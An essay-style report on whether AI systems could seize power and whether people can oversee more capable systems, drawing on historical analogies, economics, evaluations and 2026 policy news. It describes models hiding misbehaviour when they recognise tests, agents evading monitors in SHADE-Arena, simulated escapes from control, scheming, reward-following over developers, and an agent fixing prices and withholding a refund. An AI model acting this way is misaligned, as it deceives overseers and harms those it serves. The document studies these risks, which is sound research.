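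Ownership could make up for lower ability. Chief executives of family firms had lower scores than other chief executives, particularly those from the founding family who hadn't started the company themselves. They may have had useful connections or early experience of the business, but their families also had the right to appoint them.

These results may not fully carry over to AI. A company has only one chief executive, so most able people won't get the job however much ability matters. Copies of one AI model could fill many posts at once, so this limit would not apply to them in the same way. The study also can't show what would happen to a candidate whose ability was far beyond the human range. It does show that owners' choices and a candidate's own wishes affect who gets power, and both would matter for AI systems too.

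The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that ability may affect groups more than individuals. Within a country, one extra IQ point is associated with wages about 1 per cent higher, but between countries, one extra point in average IQ is associated with income per person about 6 per cent higher. At those rates, a ten-point difference corresponds to about 10 per cent higher wages for an individual, but nearly 80 per cent higher income per person for a country. Jones argues that this is because people with higher scores tend to save more and cooperate better, and much of the benefit goes to those around them.

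The national figures are much less reliable than the Swedish ones. Many countries' averages come from small or unrepresentative samples, and wealth raises test scores through better schools, food and health care. If Jones is even partly right, a study of individuals would greatly underestimate what millions of cooperating AI systems could produce. But a group can produce a lot without controlling others. Singapore, for example, has some of the world's best test results and highest incomes but doesn't govern any other country.

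### Servants who became masters

AI systems work for people who have authority over them, so servants may be a better comparison than rival species or ambitious managers. Rulers have often relied on servants who were better at fighting or administration than the rulers themselves. Some of these servants took over, but others remained servants despite their ability.

The Mamluks were enslaved soldiers in Egypt. The sultans bought them as boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry. In 1250 they helped defeat a crusade led by the king of France. When the new sultan, Turanshah, began promoting his own followers over them, they killed him, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

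The mayors of the palace took longer. They began as managers of the royal household for the Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks in what is now France and western Germany. A mayor named Pippin won control of the whole kingdom in battle in 687 but left the king on the throne. Mayors then controlled the kingdom for more than sixty years without taking the title of king. Pippin's son Charles Martel ruled without a king after 737. In 751 Charles's son, also named Pippin, deposed the last Merovingian with the pope's approval and became king himself.

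Rome's Praetorian Guard was responsible for protecting the emperors but sometimes killed them. In 193 the guardsmen murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. He ruled for nine weeks before Septimius Severus arrived with legions from the frontier, took the throne and dismissed the guard. The guardsmen could choose an emperor as long as nobody brought a larger army to Rome.

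Educated slaves and former slaves did much of the administrative work in Rome. Under the emperor Claudius, the freedmen Narcissus and Pallas handled his letters and accounts, and became two of the richest men in the empire. But soon after Claudius died in 54, his widow drove Narcissus to his death, and the next emperor, Nero, dismissed Pallas within a few months.

The Manhattan Project's physicists were probably the most intellectually gifted of these groups. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had been told the surrender terms and had refused them. Officials did not pass the petition on to Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

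| Servants | Arms | Revenue | Information | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamluks | The best troops in Egypt | Land revenue assigned to their officers | Close contact with the sultan's court | Bought and trained their own recruits |
| Mayors of the palace | Led the Frankish army | Managed the royal estates | Ran the court | Chose kings and passed the office to their sons |
| Praetorian Guard | The strongest force in Rome, but not in the empire | Depended on the emperor for pay | Daily access to the emperor | Made several emperors |
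| Claudius's freedmen | None | Kept the accounts | Read the emperor's letters | Advised on his marriage, but had no say after his death |
| Manhattan Project physicists | Built the bombs, but the army held them | None | Unmatched technical knowledge, but little about the war plans | None |

The servants who took power commanded soldiers, and those who kept it longest also had their own revenue and a way to recruit successors. The freedmen became rich and influential through their knowledge, but it could not protect them from an emperor who no longer wanted them. The physicists' knowledge gave them even less control over what they had made.

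Five cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule. Having weapons isn't enough to take power, since most armies obey their governments. The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave soldiers, deposed several sultans but never took the throne. The physicists are also a weak test of what clever people could do if they wanted power, because most supported the project and few thought of disobeying.

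The table suggests that what an AI system's operators let it hold matters as well as its skill. AI systems already have a great deal of information, including the emails, code and accounts of the companies that use them, and some can also spend money. Control of weapons would matter most if the historical pattern holds, although control of computer networks might serve the same purpose in an economy that depends on them. Succession deserves more attention than it gets, because AI companies already use their systems to help develop the models that will replace them. No Roman freedman had anything like this influence over his successor, although people still decide which models to train and when to release them.

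### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Outsiders have sometimes taken over states that were far larger than their own forces. In a 2020 post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo used three such cases to argue that an AI wouldn't need a huge advantage to take over the world:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell to him and his allies.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him.
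- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but by 1513 he had taken many of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons and ships explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. They knew when they could break a promise, and they found local enemies of the rulers they wanted to overthrow. They managed this even though they knew little about the places they invaded and were fighting among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

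Historians object most strongly to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered an empire. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without local allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors for the final assault, so roughly 99 per cent of his army was Mesoamerican. The historian Matthew Restall also rejects the story of a quick victory by a handful of Europeans in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. A Publishers Weekly review of his book called the conquest "in many respects a civil war between natives".

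This objection changes the lesson more than it removes it. Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy was central, and he imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. Carballo's account of why the allies cooperated fits that scenario well. The Aztecs collected taxes from the states they defeated but let them manage their own politics and religion, so the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect the much more direct control Spain would impose. They helped the Spanish against a rival they knew and misjudged what the Spanish wanted. A company or government that relied on a powerful AI to beat a competitor might make the same mistake.

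Disease is a harder problem for Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population before the final assault, and an epidemic had helped start a civil war among the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well, that Cortés had achieved a lot before it spread, and that Afonso had no such help. Even a state that had lost most of its people would have outnumbered the invaders many times over. But an epidemic can kill commanders, leave fields unworked and destroy confidence in rulers, so a state may lose a much larger share of its strength than of its population. The American cases are therefore better evidence about societies in crisis than about stable ones.

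Some military historians also think Kokotajlo underrates the invaders' technology. The Aztecs and Incas had no horses, no steel and no experience of fighting close formations of armoured infantry. In the Indian Ocean, local fleets could rarely defeat Portuguese ships. If the advantage was that large, these cases are weaker evidence about what a slightly superior AI could do.

The conquistadors also had some failures, though Kokotajlo says they did not have many. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. He had much the same equipment and background as Cortés, but found no empire whose capital he could seize and no large alliance to join. Cortés himself soon lost the government of Mexico to the Spanish crown, which later gave it to a viceroy. Kokotajlo's cases refute the claim that an attacker must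 begin with more resources than everyone else combined, but they give little idea of how often a small force with a modest advantage succeeds.

### Work, persuasion and business

AI systems' performance on tasks that bring money or influence is more direct evidence. The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and an agent passes if its work is at least as good.

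When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the 240 projects, or 6 of them. The following July, Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8 per cent, or about 38, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase came from improvements the testers had made to the software the models work through.

Doing a whole job still seems harder for AI systems than completing a freelance project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A freelance project usually comes with a clear brief, whereas an employee often has to work out what colleagues need. Given how fast the freelance results have improved, this gap could close soon.

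Neither test measures power, because people choose the tasks and the agent doesn't have to find clients, win their trust or collect payment. Even if it did, the money would still belong to its operator. The results are strong evidence that AI could replace many workers, so they support the argument about gradual disempowerment more directly than the argument about a seizure of power.

Persuasion could bring power more directly, since a system that can change people's minds might get them to do things it can't do itself. In an experiment published in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. In a much larger study the same year, Kobi Hackenburg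 and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and they also tended to make more false ones.

These experiments show that AI systems can shift opinions, and newer models may well do it better. But the participants only reported their opinions after a short conversation in which nobody argued the other side. Agreeing more with a policy is very different from handing over a password, breaking the law or obeying a machine against one's own interests. In real politics, people would also hear from friends, opponents and other AI systems.

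Running a business combines many of the skills an agent would need to gather resources. In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and when a customer offered $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

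Later that year, newer models with better tools made the shop mostly profitable, though the staff could still talk them into foolish decisions. One agent was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until somebody pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models in an Andon Labs simulation of running a vending machine for a year. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to make money, and it agreed on prices with its competitors and promised a customer a refund that it never sent.

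AI systems are thus becoming better at earning money, and some will cheat to do it if their instructions encourage them. But the agent running the real shop, like Claudius's freedmen, handled someone else's money. Anthropic supplied the shop's premises, starting money and legal right to trade, and could have closed it at any time.

### Would people lose what AI systems gained?

Even if AI systems became very powerful, people wouldn't necessarily become powerless. Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over others. A researcher who becomes rich by curing cancer gains power to do what she wants, and so do the patients who recover. Power over others is different, because one person can have it only if someone else is subject to it. Anyone who argues from instrumental convergence that people would lose power has to show that AI systems would use their power against people or take something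 people need.

An AI might want power over people because it needs their labour or fears that they will stop it. Bales points out that both reasons apply only within a limited range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't control people, while a vastly superior one might have little use for their labour and little to fear from their resistance, and so no reason to control them. If AI improves gradually, systems will probably pass through this range. But any system capable enough to control people may already be too capable to need them.

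Systems within the range might still do better by trading. War damages even the winner, and countries often gain more from their neighbours through trade. People under attack could try to shut the attacker down, get help from other AI systems, or ally with its AI rivals. Trade could also give AI systems a lot of influence, much as rich countries gain influence by lending to poor ones, but Bales notes that this complicates the argument for disempowerment.

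An extremely capable system could harm people without trying to control them, by using land, energy and materials that they need. Whether it would do so depends largely on the scope of its goals. A system whose goal is to give advice about one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have goals of the second kind. He adds that many systems with modest goals might together use up what people need.

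People who expect coexistence with AI often point to other species. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, apparently because they catch more rodents there than they do by themselves. People could wipe out many kinds of jellyfish but find it easier to swim elsewhere, and they protect honeybees because bees pollinate crops. A powerful AI might similarly find people useful, avoid them or ignore them.

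These examples show that a more powerful species doesn't always destroy a weaker one. We can't estimate how likely coexistence is by counting them, because most species don't compete with people for anything important. Those that do have often fared badly. In 2018 the biologist Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that wild mammals made up about 4 per cent of the total weight of all mammals, and people and their livestock made up the rest. People have destroyed wild animals' habitats mostly because they wanted the land, without wishing to harm the animals. Cattle are numerous because they are useful to people, but they have no control over their lives.

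Bales also describes a kind of coexistence in which people would keep most of the Earth while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The systems might leave the Earth alone because they cared a little about people, or because people had weapons destructive enough that an attack wouldn't be worth the risk. People would then be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, with no say in most of what happened in civilisation, but they would still have the means to live good lives. Mountain gorillas are in a similar but much worse position. Their numbers have risen to just over 1,000 because people chose to protect them, and people could stop protecting them.

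Bales ends with ten claims that would make radical disempowerment more likely, though not all of them have to be true. Three of them are that some AI systems will have goals of very wide scope, that force will serve them better than cooperation, and that they will outnumber people. Another is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems that pursue goals, which depends on decisions people are already making. Bales considers the question unsettled and guesses that AI systems won't seek power without limit.

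## Can people oversee systems more capable than themselves?

If people hand substantial power to AI systems, a lot depends on whether they can check how the systems use it and can take it back, even when a system understands the work better than they do. Owners already face a version of this problem with managers, patients with surgeons, and voters with civil servants.

### Directing someone who knows more than you do

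In economics, a principal is someone who wants a job done, and an agent is whoever does it for them. The agent's interests differ somewhat from the principal's, and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. Principal-agent theory is about how pay, contracts and monitoring can bring their interests closer together.

Suppose a project will earn its owner 100 if it succeeds. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the manager works hard and 30 per cent if he coasts. Hard work is worthwhile to him only if it raises his expected pay by at least 10. The owner sees only the result, so the manager coasts if his salary is fixed. A bonus of 20 for success is just enough to make him work hard, because doing so raises his expected bonus from 6 to 16. The owner then expects to keep 80 − 16 = 64, instead of at most 30 if the manager coasts. The manager's expected bonus is 6 more than the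 10 needed to compensate him for his effort, and economists call this excess an agency rent.

If the owner instead hires a more able manager, who succeeds 95 per cent of the time when he works hard, a bonus of 15.4 is enough to motivate him. The owner is richer than before, expecting to keep about 80, and the agency problem is smaller, with the manager's rent falling to 4.6.

The economist Robin Hanson raised an objection of this kind in 2019, in reply to an essay by Christiano on how people might lose control to AI. Hanson read the essay as predicting agency failure on a huge scale, and argued that the economic literature does not predict disaster as agents grow smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined that literature the following year. They replied that its models usually assume enforceable contracts and seldom include a principal who doesn't know what the agent can do.

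The bonus in the example works only because the manager can't take the money. Suppose he could try to steal 100 from the owner's account instead of working. Honest work is worth 4.6 to him, so if a failed theft costs him nothing, he will try it whenever his chance of success is above 4.6 per cent. If a court would fine him 100 for failing, that threshold rises to about 52 per cent. But the fine protects the owner only if the manager can't influence the court, the police or the bank. An AI system that could influence them would have a better chance of success and less to lose by failing. Hanson's objection is a good one for systems that institutions can still hold to their contracts. The economic models can't show how long institutions could do that, because enforceable contracts are one of the models' assumptions.

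### What overseers have on their side

People who oversee AI systems have some advantages that employers lack. They can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times without it remembering the earlier runs, and they can retrain it if they dislike what it does.

| Advantage | What it lets people do | What erodes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Limit a system's computing power or cut its connections | Dependence, if hospitals or banks run on the same machines |
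| Law | Deny a system property and office, and hold its developer liable | Speed, since courts and parliaments take months or years |
| Repeated testing | Find faults before release and train them away | Evaluation awareness, which is a model recognising that it is in a test |
| AI assistants | Check far more work than people have time to read | Volume of work, since people can follow up only a few of the alerts |
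| The power to stop | End a dangerous run, or withdraw a model | Speed and dependence, if people notice too late or can't afford the interruption |

American law might soon strengthen the last of these. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that a violation could cost a developer up to $20 million. Such an order would be useful only if someone had already noticed the danger.

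Dependence might do more damage than either speed or volume, because it affects both what people understand and what they can stop without serious losses. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) compares people today to managers of AI employees. He expects that once AI does all the research at an AI company, people will be more like a board of directors, relying on explanations that AI systems write for them. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it usually learns why it should from someone inside the company.

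### Tests that models recognise

OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies, such as a tool that returns unrealistic data, can reveal a test. A model that notices may give the answer its evaluators hope for, even if it would act differently in ordinary use.

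Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in only 2 per cent of all tests, and its developers will underestimate the problem by a factor of five. If a later version recognises 95 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent. The developers might think their safety training had worked, even though the model behaved exactly as before in real use.

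In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this belief, the model acted covertly less often when it suspected a test than when it didn't, so they could not rule out that awareness of the tests explained part of the improvement.

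In 2025, models could not yet distinguish tests from real use perfectly. Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts from both. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Developers can make tests more realistic and rely less on them. OpenAI now also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring a model's ordinary work gives it less chance to behave well only during tests, although it may learn that it is being monitored.

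### A chess rating for overseers

The Elo scale comes with a formula that turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. It gives a simple way to think about the gap between an overseer and a more capable system:

chance that the weaker side wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

A player who is 400 points behind wins 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent, of even contests, counting a draw as half a win. But oversight need not be an even contest. If hardware, law, testing, assistants and the power to stop the system are together worth 300 points to the overseer, the gap shrinks to 100 and the overseer's chance of winning rises to about 36 per cent. The table gives this chance for several gaps and advantages.

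| Gap in skill | No advantages | Advantages worth 300 points | Advantages worth 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9% | 36% | 64% |
| 600 | 3% | 15% | 36% |
| 800 | 1% | 5% | 15% |

If a system improves while its overseer's advantages stay the same, the overseer becomes steadily less likely to succeed. To keep a 36 per cent chance of success as the gap grows from 400 to 600 points, the overseer needs another 200 points of advantage. Better monitoring or tighter limits might provide them, but the overseer's advantage would have to grow as fast as the system's capability.

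How contests combine can matter as much as the rating. If a harmful plan has to get past five independent checks, each with a 36 per cent chance of catching it, the overseer has an 89 per cent chance of catching the plan. But if the system makes three separate attempts, each facing one such check, and needs only one to succeed, the overseer has less than a 5 per cent chance of stopping all three. So overseers do well when each dangerous action must pass many different checks, and badly when a system can keep trying. Five copies of the same monitor would provide less protection than five independent checks, because the copies are likely to miss the same things.

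The figure of 300 points is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. The model also assumes that the system always tries to beat its overseer, as a chess player would, but a well-aligned system wouldn't try and a partly aligned one might try only rarely. The model reduces ability to one number, although a system might be brilliant at programming and poor at predicting how officials will react. It also treats the contest as repeatable, like a chess game, although an overseer who loses badly enough might not get another chance.

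### How weaker overseers have done

Joshua Engels and colleagues applied the Elo approach in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They took models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. Then they measured how well models of different strength played each side of four oversight games, and fitted a curve to each game's results. They used the curves to calculate the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check one that is stronger still.

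For a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, even the best chain of AI overseers stopped a simulated attempt to escape control only 9.4 per cent of the time. The best chains succeeded 10 per cent of the time at finding flaws that a model had deliberately put into code, 13.5 per cent at Mafia, a party game about identifying a hidden opponent, and 51.7 per cent at debate. The rates for all but debate are close to the 9 per cent that the Elo formula gives an overseer with no advantages, and all four fell further for stronger systems. The games were artificial and the models are now old, but the results are a warning against assuming that a chain of AI overseers will work just because each overseer is only slightly weaker than the system it oversees.

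Debate has also helped human judges in experiments. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one, and a weaker model acting as judge improved from 48 to 76 per cent. However, these judges lacked information more than ability, and either debater could quote the story to them, so they were in a better position than a judge who can read all the evidence and still not understand it.

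In another 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training on human approval can make oversight harder, even when nobody trains the model to mislead people. Volunteers had a few minutes to check a model's answers. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the volunteers approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems.

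SHADE-Arena, a test that Kutasov and others published in 2025, gives an agent an ordinary office task and a secret harmful one, then asks a second model to judge from the record whether the agent misbehaved. The best monitor would rank a harmful record as more suspicious than an innocent one 87 per cent of the time. The most successful agent finished both tasks unnoticed in 27 per cent of attempts. Later that year, Neil Kale and colleagues used the same test and a similar one, and found that weaker models could consistently monitor stronger agents if the researchers organised the monitor's work well. However, monitors became much less reliable when the agents knew about them.

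Harmful records are rare in real use, so a monitor that scores 87 per cent may still flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents produce a million records a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of harmful records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will flag about 10,008 records, of which 8 are harmful. If a person needs five minutes to read each one, the company needs more than 100 full-time reviewers to find those eight. The company can reduce false alarms by setting the monitor to flag fewer records, but it will then miss more of the harmful ones. Kale and colleagues found that people helped most when they looked only at cases a monitor had already flagged, so paying people to review these cases may be worthwhile.

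### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks improvements of this kind will fail once the difference between people and AI systems is large enough. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligent systems would absorb power from the people who built them instead of giving those people power. To control a system, people have to understand roughly what it is doing and be able to change its behaviour and stop it. Aguirre thinks people would lose all three abilities as systems became much faster and more complex than humans, even if no system set out to deceive them.

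He compares people in this position to a chief executive who lives far more slowly than her staff. If they work 50 times as fast as she does, they do ten weeks' work during her eight-hour day. By the time she has read a report, the situation it describes is over. Even if the staff are entirely loyal, they have to make nearly every decision without her, and they choose what goes in the few summaries she has time to read. She can give only general orders and must trust the staff to interpret them, so in practice they run the company, even though she keeps full formal authority.

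The best reply is that overseers don't have to keep up with everything a system does. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, according to *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model produced a machine-verified resolution of Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations for moving fluids. The program that checks such a proof is far simpler than the model that found it, and the check works whether or not the model was trying to mislead anyone. People can also limit how fast a system acts. Similarly, an executive who works more slowly than her staff could require her approval before anyone spends more than a certain amount, signs a contract or replaces a senior manager, and the staff would then have to wait for her.

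This reply works well where people can state in advance what counts as a good result, or which actions are hard to reverse. It works less well for running a business or advising a government, where a bad decision may look sensible for years and harm can build up from many small steps that each seem harmless. Waiting for people also slows the system down, so competition pushes operators to loosen the limits that would answer Aguirre's argument. His argument is persuasive about a superintelligence that works at full speed with wide authority, but it doesn't show that people must give a system that speed and authority, unless competition leaves them no choice.

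Altman and Brockman have accepted part of his argument. They wrote in November that even if developers aligned an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

### What Hobbhahn told the Senate

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 about scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. He warned that models' capabilities are improving faster than the tools to monitor and control them. As one example, he cited a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

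No similar figure exists for oversight, so nobody can compare the two trends. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of a harmful plan, but this tool seems to be getting worse. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. A year earlier, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and couldn't be fully understood. Developers could train other models to translate, but Hobbhahn called that a "very brittle solution" and knew of no reliable one.

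Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that about 1,200 of the agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at one minute each would take one person more than seven months of full-time work.

Hobbhahn asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and work to keep models' reasoning readable. In making these proposals, Hobbhahn assumed that developers can still repair oversight, a more hopeful view than Aguirre's.

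### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. By then the company may have used the model internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could have tampered with its successor. Testing the model alone also can't show whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does, or how the company responds to what they find. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as its employees.

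In September 2026, several leading AI companies promised outsiders "employee-like" access (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Altman made the pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, and two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised.

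| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
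| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of how such an arrangement works. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce takes no payment and can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. These last three terms are sensible protections against a whitewash. But Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models, so the public will learn least about the most capable systems.

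Apollo has the hardest job. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what a developer should be able to show before it continues:

- Training did not reward the model for undermining its developers' control.
- Demanding tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

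An evaluator would need to see training records, test results, internal use and the monitoring system to check all of these. On 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could at best check part of the claim about training and would have little evidence for checking the other three.

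The dispute is public only because Apollo Research insisted on the right to describe the limits on its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. Describing the limits can't make up for missing evidence, but it should stop anyone from mistaking a narrow check for a finding that the system is safe.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

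*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) says the sources described models that were far more capable than any public one and were hard, in some cases impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models.

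The sources are anonymous and the report includes no measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether "impossible to control" means that a model defeated good safeguards or that the safeguards were poor. Still, the number of sources makes it unlikely that only a few people are worried. If they are right, keeping the models inside the company would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would leave the models where Apollo is most concerned about misalignment, because a misaligned model there can reach the code and training data of the next one.

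### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Another way to keep oversight possible is to stop the gap between AI systems' abilities and people's from growing too large. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence for this purpose on 30 November, in the statement that includes their concession about control. AI companies would agree on the limits together, and could loosen them as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

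Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, commented that OpenAI's proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description if companies can raise the limit whenever they like, but too harsh if a company would have to stop whenever it couldn't show adequate safeguards.

A limit also needs a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from written material. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

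perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of the perplexity, which they call the loss.

The measure is attractive because it is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as pretraining improves, and it stays informative, unlike a benchmark on which models already get full marks. It also captures gains from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

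Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a limit on loss, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

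OpenAI's own figures support his point about what the measure misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and to work as agents, mostly through later stages of training. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted all of these advances. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because each divides text into pieces differently and trains on different data.

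A limit that discouraged pretraining but not reinforcement learning might do the most harm by pushing developers towards reinforcement learning. In the experiments on o3, the model learned during that stage to follow its grader rather than its developers when the two conflicted. Such a limit could therefore produce models that were no less capable but harder to trust.

Kaplan still wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, and says that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Anthropic has also acted alone. EconoTimes reports that the company has postponed its next large pretraining run until at least January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research.

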